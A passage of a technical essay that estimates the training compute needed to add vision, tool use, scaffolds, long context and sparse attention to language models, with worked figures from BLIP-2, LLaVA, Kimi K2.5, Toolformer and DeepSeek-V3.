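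They also leave out the cost of producing data. For BLIP-2, Li and colleagues had an existing captioning model write ten captions for each web image, more than a billion in total. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the 158,000 examples. They used GPT-4 as a text-only model, so they gave it captions and object coordinates instead of the pictures. A small academic team could build LLaVA partly because it could buy the output of a much more expensive model.

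The modules that took less compute to train sometimes performed better. BLIP-2 scored 65.0% on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, against 56.3% for Flamingo, when neither had been trained on examples from the benchmark. Flamingo led by 50.6% to 45.9% on OK-VQA, whose questions require knowledge that the picture does not contain. Li and colleagues suggest that Flamingo's much larger language model contained more of that knowledge.

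By 2024, the compute needed to add vision to language models had risen again. Training the final models in *Cambrian-1* (2024) took up to four days on a TPU-V4-512, part of one of Google's TPU clusters. That is still short by pre-training standards.

### Whether a better language model improves the same module

Li and colleagues came close to a direct test by connecting the same Q-Former design to several language models. The OPT models were ordinary pre-trained models, while the FlanT5 models were also fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the accuracy with the larger of the two encoders they tried. GQA is another benchmark of questions about pictures.

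| Language model | Parameters | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 2.7 billion | 52.3% | 31.7% | 34.6% |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 52.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FlanT5-XL | about 3 billion | 63.0% | 40.7% | 44.2% |
| FlanT5-XXL | 11 billion | 65.0% | 45.9% | 44.7% |

A larger language model in the same family always helped, by about 5 points on OK-VQA, where it can supply missing knowledge, but by only 0.3 to 2 points on VQAv2. A language model cannot recover visual details that the encoder missed. The choice of family mattered more than size. FlanT5-XL beat an OPT model twice as large by more than 10 points on VQAv2. FlanT5's instruction training may not be the only reason, because the two families also differ in architecture.

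A stronger language model therefore gets more out of the same kind of module, but the developer still has to retrain the module for each language model. The larger OPT model also takes 2.5 times as much compute per token in the second training stage. Li and colleagues did not vary the number of images, so their results do not establish whether a larger model could reach a fixed score with less data or compute.

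Flamingo's results are consistent with this. Its accuracy on VQAv2 was 49.2% with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters, 51.8% with 7 billion and 56.3% with 70 billion. The trainable layers also grew, from 1.4 to 10.2 billion parameters, and may account for some of the improvement.

### Text and images trained together in Kimi K2.5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used the more expensive approach for Kimi K2.5, an open model that accepts text, images and video. Its base, Kimi K2, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot had pre-trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it then resumed training from a checkpoint near the end of that run, using another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, and then about 700 billion tokens to extend the context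 length.

By the training formula, pre-training K2 took

6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and the mixed stage took the same again. With the later stage, the cost share is about 105%. The parameters specific to vision are almost negligible by comparison. Moonshot started from an existing encoder of about 400 million parameters, which is 0.04% of the size of K2.

Preparing the encoder also took little compute. Moonshot trained it on about 1 trillion tokens while it was connected to a small language model with 3 billion active parameters instead of K2. This works out to roughly 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used in the mixed stage. In a very short second step, Moonshot trained only the projector to fit K2. The procedure up to this point resembles LLaVA's, but nearly all of the compute went to what followed, when Moonshot trained the encoder and the whole language model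 together.

Only part of that compute went to vision, because the training mixture also contained text. Moonshot added new text and increased the weight of programming data. If one token in ten came from images, the ratio that did best in Moonshot's experiments, those tokens account for about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 10% of the compute used to train the base model. This is still more than all the compute used to train Flamingo.

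Counting image tokens does not separate the compute used for vision from the compute used for text, because training on one kind of data affected results on the other. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks, K2.5's score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Some of the compute used for images therefore improved text performance. K2.5 also later became the base of a coding model, which benefits from the text and code in K2.5's training mixture.

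A better way to measure the compute used for vision would be to compare K2.5 with a text-only model that Moonshot had trained for equally long. The difference would include the encoder, the text that the images displaced, and some lost efficiency, since Moonshot reports that mixed training was 90% as efficient as text-only training. It could be far smaller than 15 trillion tokens' worth of compute. Nobody outside Moonshot can calculate it without knowing how much text training the company would have done anyway.

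Joint training also reduced the need for visual examples in the next step, fine-tuning. Developers commonly fine-tune vision models on worked examples of reasoning about pictures, but such examples are scarce. Moonshot fine-tuned K2.5 on text alone, including programs that manipulate images, and found that the model could then count and locate objects in pictures. Adding visual examples at this stage made the results worse, possibly because good ones were hard to obtain. After text-only fine-tuning, the model sometimes ignored images, so Moonshot used reinforcement learning on visual tasks to correct this.

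### What attachment gives up

An attached module gives a language model a usable description of a picture, which the language model can then interpret using all its existing knowledge. The description may lack detail. With the smaller of its two encoders, BLIP-2 produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers for a picture, and the Q-Former passes on 32 vectors of 768, about a tenth as many numbers. The language model may also fill gaps with plausible guesses, a risk that Alayrac and colleagues acknowledge for Flamingo. Liu and colleagues show two separate conversations in which LLaVA describes the same photograph, first as a man ironing clothes on the back of a minivan, and then as a man standing on top of a yellow SUV and holding a ladder.

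Moonshot's experiments suggest that vision works better when it is added early in training. The company trained models on the same total amounts of text and images, with images making up about 10% of all tokens. It varied only when the images were introduced and how concentrated they were from then on.

| Images begin after | Share of images from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Code |
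|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 24.8 |
| 50% of training | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 24.0 |
| 80% of training | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 24.0 |

Introducing images late lowered scores by 4.8 points on visual reasoning and 4.2 on reading text in images, and text knowledge scores fell too. Differences of a point or less may be noise. All three models continued to train on images and text together, so a frozen language model with a small projector might fall further behind than the model in the last row. K2.5's training does not match the first row. Moonshot calls it a native multimodal model and kept the mixture constant once images were introduced, but by then the model had trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens of text, about half of its total training.

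In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) define a native model more strictly, as one that trains on text and images from the start and has no pre-trained parts. They trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters, to test whether a separate image encoder is an advantage in itself. Their late-fusion models had a separate encoder, while their early-fusion models passed square patches of each image through a single simple layer directly into the main network.

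With equal compute, late fusion, which uses a separate image encoder, and early fusion, which does not, reached about the same loss. Loss fell as compute to the power −0.0494 with late fusion and −0.0492 with early fusion. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, used less memory and needed fewer parameters for the same result, which makes the finished model cheaper to run. After fine-tuning, 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 47.6% on visual questions with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion. Both designs were trained from scratch, so the weaker results Moonshot got from adding vision late probably have more to do with when the images were introduced than with the encoder.

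Shukor and colleagues also compared native training with the continued training of an existing language model, which had 1 billion parameters and had been trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The native model caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data. On text, and on documents that combine text and pictures, it needed up to 1 trillion. Training a model of this size on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, while pre-training the text model had taken at least 1.2 × 10²². Native training therefore uses less compute for a developer that would otherwise have to run both stages. A developer that already has the text model saves up to 1 trillion tokens of training by starting from it. These models are hundreds of times smaller than K2, and Shukor and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to very large models.

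## Tools, prompts and scaffolds measured in training compute

A language model that can describe a photograph may still get long division wrong, and it has no access to today's date. Developers can fill such gaps with tools, better prompts or a scaffold, which is a program that decides what text the model receives, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. These additions are hard to compare because a ten-point gain on an arithmetic test and a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress.

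Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared additions such as tools, prompts and scaffolds by converting published results into compute-equivalent gains, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, typically using less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train the base model.

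### Calculating a compute-equivalent gain

The calculation for one addition on one benchmark has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the addition.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the addition.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the addition would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

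Toolformer (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) is an early entry in the survey. It is a model that learned to call a calculator, a calendar, a translation system, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system. The researchers started from GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, and had it produce its own training data. They showed it a few examples of tool calls and let it insert calls into ordinary web text. For example, in a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, it could insert a request to divide 400 by 1,400 just before the percentage. The researchers ran each call and kept it only if the result made the next words easier to predict. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls. When the finished model writes a call, a program pauses it, runs the tool and inserts the answer.

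On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-J scored 7.5% and Toolformer 40.4%. The far larger GPT-3 scored 14.0%. Pre-training took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-J and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so

C′ ÷ C > 3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 20

The result is a lower bound because GPT-3 scored far below Toolformer. On general question answering, Toolformer scored higher than a model with about 7 times GPT-J's training compute but lower than GPT-3, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of between 7 and 20. Toolformer showed no significant gain in translation.

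Fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 texts, each up to 1,024 tokens long. That is about 260 million tokens and 9.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.06% of GPT-J's pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues round this to 0.1%. The figure excludes the compute used to generate the training data. For the calculator alone, GPT-J processed more than a million documents to produce a few thousand useful calls. If those documents averaged 1,000 tokens, a single forward pass over them took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than the fine-tuning itself. Even with several such passes, the total would stay below 1% of pre-training compute.

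The ASDiv result also shows how coarse the measure can be. With its tools switched off, the fine-tuned model scored 14.8%, slightly above GPT-3. The same four steps would therefore give fine-tuning alone a gain of over 20 on this benchmark. The calculator raised the score by another 25.6 points but would not raise that lower bound.

### Gains and costs of eight techniques

The table gives eight of the survey's estimates. The running cost is a multiple of what the model cost to run without the addition.

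| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost share | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT | over 13 on answering questions | about 0.01% | 1× |
| Text retrieval | over 43 on one dataset, less on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1× |
| Data cleaning | about 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 on hard mathematics | about 10% | 1× |
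| Verification | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | none | 5× to 50× |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on several benchmarks | none | 10× |
| LATS | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80× |

To make WebGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people using a web browser to answer questions. Text retrieval searches a database for passages similar to what the model is writing and feeds them into the model through added layers. Data cleaning here means fine-tuning Google's PaLM on scientific papers that keep the mathematical notation ordinary cleaning strips out.

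In verification, the model writes 100 solutions to a problem, and a copy fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions picks the best. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt. A chain-of-thought prompt includes examples with written-out reasoning, which leads the model to reason step by step before it answers. LATS is a scaffold that has the model try several actions, reflect on the failures and continue from the most promising attempt.

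Techniques that need little or no training tend to use much more compute each time the model runs. The clearest case is verification, which let a model outperform one 26 times its size. Verification multiplied the smaller model's compute per question by 200, so each answer took nearly eight times as much compute as one from the larger model. Using the smaller model saves about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of pre-training. At 200 tokens per solution, the extra compute for answering cancels that saving after about 650 million questions, which is a very large number for a research group but a modest one for a popular product.

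With chain-of-thought prompting, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat the 540-billion-parameter version without it on two sets of math problems. The smaller model wrote ten times as many tokens, so its compute per answer was roughly the same as the larger model's, at about 15% more.

Toolformer and WebGPT may only seem to escape this trade-off, because the figures for the compute they use at run time are incomplete. Toolformer's question-answering tool is a language model, and Schick and colleagues point out that Toolformer calls tools without taking into account how much compute they use. A model that browses the web also needs compute to process the pages it opens.

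### Techniques that need a large enough model

Schick and colleagues repeated their procedure on four smaller models, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The two smallest gained little from the tools, apart from some benefit from the Wikipedia search. The ability to use the tools appeared at about 775 million parameters. Larger models solved more problems without tools but also used the tools better, so the tools still made a large difference even for GPT-J.

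In the survey, few-shot prompting and chain of thought similarly help small models little, and the improvement usually grows with model size. These additions are therefore linked to compute scaling, but differently from the Python experiments, where a larger base model needed less data. A calculator is no easier to connect to a larger model, but connecting one doesn't help models below a certain size.

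Very small models still have this problem in 2026. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a test in which models with 2 to 3 billion parameters could do worse with a minimal scaffold than with a plain prompt.

Stronger models can also help weaker ones by writing their scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini improved when it wrote its own scaffold, and improved much more when stronger models wrote the scaffold. Scaling up one model can therefore reduce the labour needed to add capabilities to another that has not been scaled up.

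### How reliable the 2023 estimates are

Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on results in other papers and ran no experiments. Most of those papers compared only a few model sizes, so many of the estimates are lower bounds. Some of the larger models were also trained on too little data for their size. A model trained better with the same compute would have scored higher, making the addition look less valuable.

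This made a large difference for chain of thought. The gain of 9 comes from the PaLM models, the largest of which was undertrained. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate from models that were probably better trained, starting at 52 billion parameters, and got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven datasets. Some of the drop is because the tasks were less mathematical. On an eighth dataset, of algebra problems, chain of thought raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than 10 points, but the calculated gain was 0.05, which would imply that chain of thought was harmful. Without chain of thought, that model had scored worse than the 52-billion-parameter one, so there was no upward trend on which to base the calculation.

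The measure doesn't work when extra training compute barely improves a benchmark score, because C′ then becomes enormous or undefined. When Davidson and colleagues extrapolated PaLM's scores on a hard mathematics benchmark, they got a gain of 1.2 million for data cleaning combined with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. They consider some of these figures implausibly high. For many scaffolds, the gain can't be calculated. One of their examples connects GPT-4 to laboratory equipment so that it can carry out chemical syntheses, which no amount of pre-training would let a model do without the equipment.

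Even an accurate gain applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. Training with twenty times the compute would improve a model at most tasks, whereas a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. Researchers also tend to publish results on benchmarks where their technique does well, which raises the estimates.

The compute estimates exclude human labour. In one verification study, people labelled 800,000 individual reasoning steps as right or wrong. The survey puts the fine-tuning compute at about 0.001% of pre-training compute, but at five seconds a label, the labelling would have taken more than 1,100 hours.

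Epoch AI, which took part in the survey, gives a typical gain of 5 to 30 times in its summary. That range is best read as an order of magnitude for useful techniques on suitable tasks. Davidson and colleagues are more confident in the overall picture than in any single estimate. They leave open how the gains change as training compute grows and how much several additions achieve together, though they suspect that combined gains are smaller than the product of the individual ones.

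### Whether scaffolds still help stronger models

Tests of scaffolds (often called harnesses in recent papers) on newer models are relevant to both questions. Many of these tests involve programming. The most common benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

Scaffolds affect scores on this benchmark less than they used to. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%.

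Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in *Beyond the Model* by comparing more elaborate scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple one that gives the model little more than a command line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13.6 points higher with OpenHands than with mini-SWE-agent, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 5.5 points higher. In their own tests, on a harder benchmark of the same kind, the advantage of OpenCode fell from 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with a newer one.

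A smaller gain in points does not necessarily mean a smaller compute-equivalent gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.4% with OpenHands, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.9% with the simple scaffold. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 70.4% with OpenHands, while the larger Claude 4 Opus scored 67.6% with the simple scaffold. In both cases, switching to OpenHands raised the score more than switching to the better model, even though the gain from OpenHands was less than half as many points for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Expressing these gains as compute ratios would require knowing each model's training compute.

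Stronger models gained more on less familiar tasks. Hu and colleagues also used ProgramBench, where the model has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Weaker models did no better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, but the newest ones did. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1% to 52.5%. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug-fixing tasks, which would leave less room for a scaffold to improve results on those tasks.

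In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a related, preregistered prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffold. GAIA's questions call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where the choice among three scaffolds changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, the most of any model. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs are counted as wrong answers, the difference falls to 14 points, less than for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two.

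Both studies ran the models without their built-in reasoning, the step-by-step working that recent models produce without being asked. A scaffold that makes a model plan and check its work may partly replace that reasoning, so these results could overstate how much scaffolds help in normal use.

Chance variation also makes the effect of a scaffold harder to measure. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same scaffold changed as many. On a larger set of about 450 tasks, most differences between scaffolds were no more than 2 to 5 points. But with one model, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached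 the length limit. With another model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

The cost of using a scaffold varied more than the scores did. For some models the most expensive of the three cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for one model it cost three to four times as much. Liu and Han also cite a test of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, in which token use nearly doubled without a significant gain in score. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that every release ran the same 50 tasks twice with the same model.

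The gains from separate additions also don't simply multiply when the additions are combined. Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and then all together. With Qwen3.7-Max on ProgramBench, a set of file-handling tools added 4.6 points and specialised helper agents added 5.9, while compressing the model's record of its earlier work lowered the score by 4.9. The full set, which also included planning and written guides, added 7.4 points. This was more than any single component added, but less than the 10.5 points the best two would add together if their effects were additive. Leaving out the compression might close some of that gap.

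### What later models absorbed

Training now supplies some of what scaffolds once did. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested the parts of a scaffold separately on tasks that require building machine-learning systems. It compared a model that could only write a complete program and read the error message with one that could open files, run code and fix mistakes as it went. This access made by far the largest difference of anything tested. Once the model had it, the search strategies that older scaffolds impose added no significant improvement.

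Adding scaffolding sometimes made results worse. On a set of 14 tasks, a single agent working for 24 hours reached the medal standard of the original human competitions in 55.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% for three agents that could message one another. With every frontier model in the study, the single agent matched or beat four elaborate scaffolds published by other groups. One of those scaffolds did better on average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that training models to work as coding agents has replaced much of what scaffold designers used to build by hand.

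Chain of thought moved into training in the same way. *Exstill* (2026) traces it from a prompting technique in 2022 to the RL training of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Adding the old prompt to a model that already reasons can now make results worse, according to work on psychological tasks cited in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025). Reasoning still takes extra compute each time the model runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averages 67.1% across eight benchmarks at a low reasoning setting and 76.3% at the highest, which uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

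*Tool-to-Self* (2026) appears to show this absorption in progress. During RL on questions about images, the advantage of having a tool peaked at 6.4 percentage points early in training and then fell to 3.6, which may mean that the model was learning to do part of the tool's work itself. The model will always need a tool that goes back to the original image for questions that depend on detail the image encoder discards. Models will also always need a tool like Toolformer's calendar, because training can't teach them the date on which they will later be used.

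How much a model can learn from scaffolded work depends partly on its size. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which student models were trained to reproduce the results of teacher models working inside scaffolds. Students the same size as their teachers performed worse than them. Larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. What a model learns from one scaffold may also not transfer fully to others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

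Absorbing a scaffold into the model moves the one-off compute from the scaffold to post-training, where it can be much larger than the 0.1% or less of training compute that the survey recorded for tool use. Brilliantov and colleagues note that training models for machine-learning engineering is hard to scale because each attempt can last 24 hours. Just evaluating a model with three attempts at each of the 75 tasks in their main benchmark takes 5,400 GPU-hours, with one GPU per attempt.

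## Long context and sparse attention added to DeepSeek-V3

An agent that works on one task for 24 hours builds up a long record of the files it has read and the commands it has run, but it can use only the part that fits in its context. The Chinese company DeepSeek extended the context of its open model DeepSeek-V3 from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, and later added a module that reduces the compute needed to process long contexts. DeepSeek reported the chip-hours for the first addition and the training tokens for both.

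### What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts the training time on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and assumes each chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of pre-training |
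|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 100% |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 4.5% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | |

Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on 1.5 million examples, followed by reinforcement learning. Extending the context took 24 times as long as both together.

These figures cover only the official training of V3, not earlier research and test runs. They apparently also exclude the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that generated some of V3's fine-tuning examples.

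### Why a model trained on short texts fails on long ones

A language model relates tokens to one another through attention. In each layer, the model computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more that earlier token influences the result. Each layer of V3 has 128 units, called heads, that each make their own comparison in parallel.

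The match also has to reflect how far apart the two tokens are. V3 reserves 64 numbers in each query and key for position and treats them as 32 pairs. It turns each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the difference between the query's angle and the key's is proportional to the distance between the tokens. Each pair turns at a different speed. With the usual settings, the fastest completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000.

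DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens. V3's rotary position embedding encodes position by rotating pairs of query and key components, and the slowest pair turns by only 31 degrees over that length. Over 128K tokens (131,072), it makes almost three full turns. The model hasn't been trained on most of those angles, so it can't match queries and keys reliably at such distances. It must also find the relevant token among 32 times as many candidates, and it hasn't been trained on texts in which a sentence depends on something a hundred pages earlier.

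DeepSeek rescaled the model's position encoding with YaRN, a method from 2023. The encoding rotates pairs of query and key dimensions as position increases, each pair at its own speed. At DeepSeek's settings, YaRN slows a pair by a factor of 40 if it would not complete a turn within the original 4,096 tokens. The slowest pair then turns by about 25 degrees over 128K tokens, which is within the range it covered in pre-training. Pairs that complete more than 32 turns within 4,096 tokens keep their speed, since the model has already learned from them at every angle and needs them to tell neighbouring tokens apart. Pairs between these two limits slow down by a smaller factor. YaRN also multiplies queries and keys by 0.1 × ln 40 + 1, or about 1.37, which gives the tokens that best match a query more weight relative to the others.

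After rescaling, the angles fall in a familiar range but lie closer together, so the model still needs some training to distinguish them. It doesn't have to relearn grammar, facts or how to look something up in a text, which is probably why a short run was enough. DeepSeek trained for 1,000 steps on sequences of 32K tokens and another 1,000 on sequences of 128K, at the same low learning rate as at the end of pre-training.

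### The cost of a longer context

Each of the two phases used about 63 billion tokens. Together they used 0.85% as many tokens as pre-training but 4.5% as many GPU-hours, so each token took about five times as many GPU-hours as in pre-training.

Most of the difference comes from attention. Based on the dimensions of V3's heads, attention in a 128K sequence takes about 3.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token in a forward pass, averaged over the sequence. The active parameters take 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and the training formula counts only that compute. With attention included, the average token in the two phases should take about 3.3 times as much compute as a token in pre-training. The rest of the fivefold difference may come from less efficient use of the chips on long sequences.

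Another developer also used little compute to extend a model's context. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, says the long-context stage of its 32-billion-parameter model took about one extra day on 1,024 GPUs, or roughly 25,000 GPU-hours, including evaluations.

After the extension, V3 did well at every length up to 128K tokens on a test that asks the model to find a sentence hidden in a long text. That is an easy use of a long context, and DeepSeek evidently wanted more. For V3.1, released in August 2025, DeepSeek collected more long documents, returned to the original V3 base and lengthened the 32K phase to 630 billion tokens and the 128K phase to 209 billion. The new extension took about 620,000 GPU-hours, if the first extension's hours are divided between its two phases by estimated FLOP. That is 23% of the GPU-hours used for pre-training and about five times as many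 as the first extension took.

### How the indexer selects tokens

A longer context also raises the running cost, because each new token is compared with every earlier one. DeepSeek reduced this cost in V3.2, released experimentally in September 2025 and in final form that December. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the only architectural change from V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, was sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected earlier tokens.

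A small module called the lightning indexer makes the selection. For the current token t and each earlier token s, it calculates a score:

I(t, s) = Σ_j w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

- q(t, j) is the current token's query in the indexer's head j.
- k(s) is the earlier token's key, which all the heads share.
- ReLU replaces negative matches with zero.
- w(t, j) is the weight of head j, which depends on the current token.

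The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128K context, that is one token in 64. The indexer still scores every token in the context, but it has few heads and can calculate with 8-bit numbers, so each comparison takes far less computation than in the main attention.

DeepSeek trained the indexer in two stages:

1. It froze the rest of the model and kept full attention switched on. For each token, it added up the attention that all the main heads paid to each earlier token and trained the indexer to predict the resulting distribution. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
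2. It switched on the selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps, on 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned to predict the next token from the selected ones, while the indexer went on learning to match the main model's attention to them.

The first stage resembles training a vision projector on a frozen language model, and it used only 0.014% as many tokens as pre-training. The second stage accounted for nearly all of the compute used in the two stages.

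### The cost share of sparse attention

The two stages used 6.4% as many tokens as pre-training, so the training formula estimates that they also used 6.4% as much compute. DeepSeek's report gives no GPU-hours for them, and the experience with context extension suggests that an estimate based on tokens alone may be too low.

At V3's pre-training rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, the two stages would take about 170,000 GPU-hours. If every token needed as much compute as in a 128K sequence with full attention, they would take about 1.3 million GPU-hours. The true figure is probably closer to the lower estimate, because the second stage used sparse attention.

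| Addition | Training tokens | Share of pre-training tokens | GPU-hours | Share of pre-training GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context extension for V3 | 126 billion | 0.9% | 119,000 | 4.5% |
| Longer extension for V3.1 | 839 billion | 5.7% | about 620,000 (estimate) | 23% |
| Sparse attention for V3.2 | 946 billion | 6.4% | 170,000 to 1.3 million (estimate) | 6% to 48% |

Even the lowest estimate for adding sparse attention is 34 times the GPU-hours of V3's entire post-training. DeepSeek also had to repeat post-training on the converted base. The post-training budget for the final V3.2 was more than 10% of the pre-training cost, although most of it went towards better reasoning and tool use, which DeepSeek would have wanted with or without sparse attention.

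### What sparse attention saves in use

DeepSeek measured running costs on its own service, again at $2 per GPU-hour, and published them as curves that rise with a token's position in the context. The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* reports that, at 128K tokens, reading input became about 3.5 times cheaper and writing output 6 to 7 times cheaper. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* gives approximate dollar amounts, which appear to be for output. The cost per million tokens fell from $0.60 to $0.10 at 32K tokens of context, and from $2.30 to $0.30 at 128K.

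At $2 an hour, the training cost an estimated $340,000 to $2.6 million. Sparse attention saves about $2 per million tokens written at a context of 128K, so DeepSeek would recover the cost after 170 billion to 1.3 trillion such tokens. At 32K it saves only $0.50 per million, so recovering the cost would take four times as many tokens. Below 2,048 tokens it saves nothing, because the model selects every earlier token anyway. Sparse attention therefore pays off for a company that serves many users with long documents or long-running agents, and much less for one whose users ask short questions.

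Sparse attention takes a large amount of training compute once, then reduces the compute needed for each later use. Verification, which involves writing 100 solutions and picking the best, instead needs little training but multiplies the compute used for every answer.

DeepSeek (2025) passed on at least part of the saving by cutting its prices by more than half on the day of release. According to The Decoder, the price per million tokens fell from $0.56 to $0.28 for new input, from $0.07 to $0.028 for input the service had already processed and stored, and from $1.68 to $0.42 for output. These prices are the same at every context length, although DeepSeek's costs vary with length. If the readings of the curves are right, a million output tokens at 128K used to cost DeepSeek $2.30, more than the $1.68 it charged, and now cost $0.30, less than the $0.42 it charges.

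### Whether the model got worse

DeepSeek gave the experimental V3.2, which uses sparse attention, the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus so that it could compare the two. On the 14 benchmarks DeepSeek lists, V3.2 scored higher on seven, lower on six and the same on one. Its largest drops were 2.5 points on a mathematics competition and 1.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On a long-context benchmark run by outsiders, V3.2 scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus.

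The comparison shows that the whole procedure did little or no damage, but it can't isolate the effect of sparse attention because the sparse model had also trained on 946 billion more tokens of long-context data. A model with full attention might have improved with the same extra training. If so, sparse attention reduced quality somewhat, and the extra data made up for it.

For the same reason, not all of the training should be counted as compute for adding sparse attention. Other developers converted their models with far less training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a conversion to DeepSeek's design that used 20 billion tokens in the sparse stage, about a 47th of DeepSeek's figure, and reports long-context results close to those of the version with full attention. It reports that the conversion reduced attention computation on long sequences by a factor of 1.5 to 2. *LongCat Sparse Attention*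 (2026) describes a switch made during the last third of long-context training, after a warm-up of 7.5 billion tokens, so much of the conversion took place during training that the models would have needed anyway. DeepSeek could perhaps have converted V3.1 with a small fraction of the training it used. If so, most of the possible reduction in compute comes from a better procedure and not from a larger base model.

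### The remaining cost of the indexer

The indexer limits how far the compute needed to run the model can fall. It scores every earlier token for each new one, so its total compute still grows with the square of the context length. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that the indexer takes up a significant share of attention compute in long contexts, because every layer runs its own indexer.

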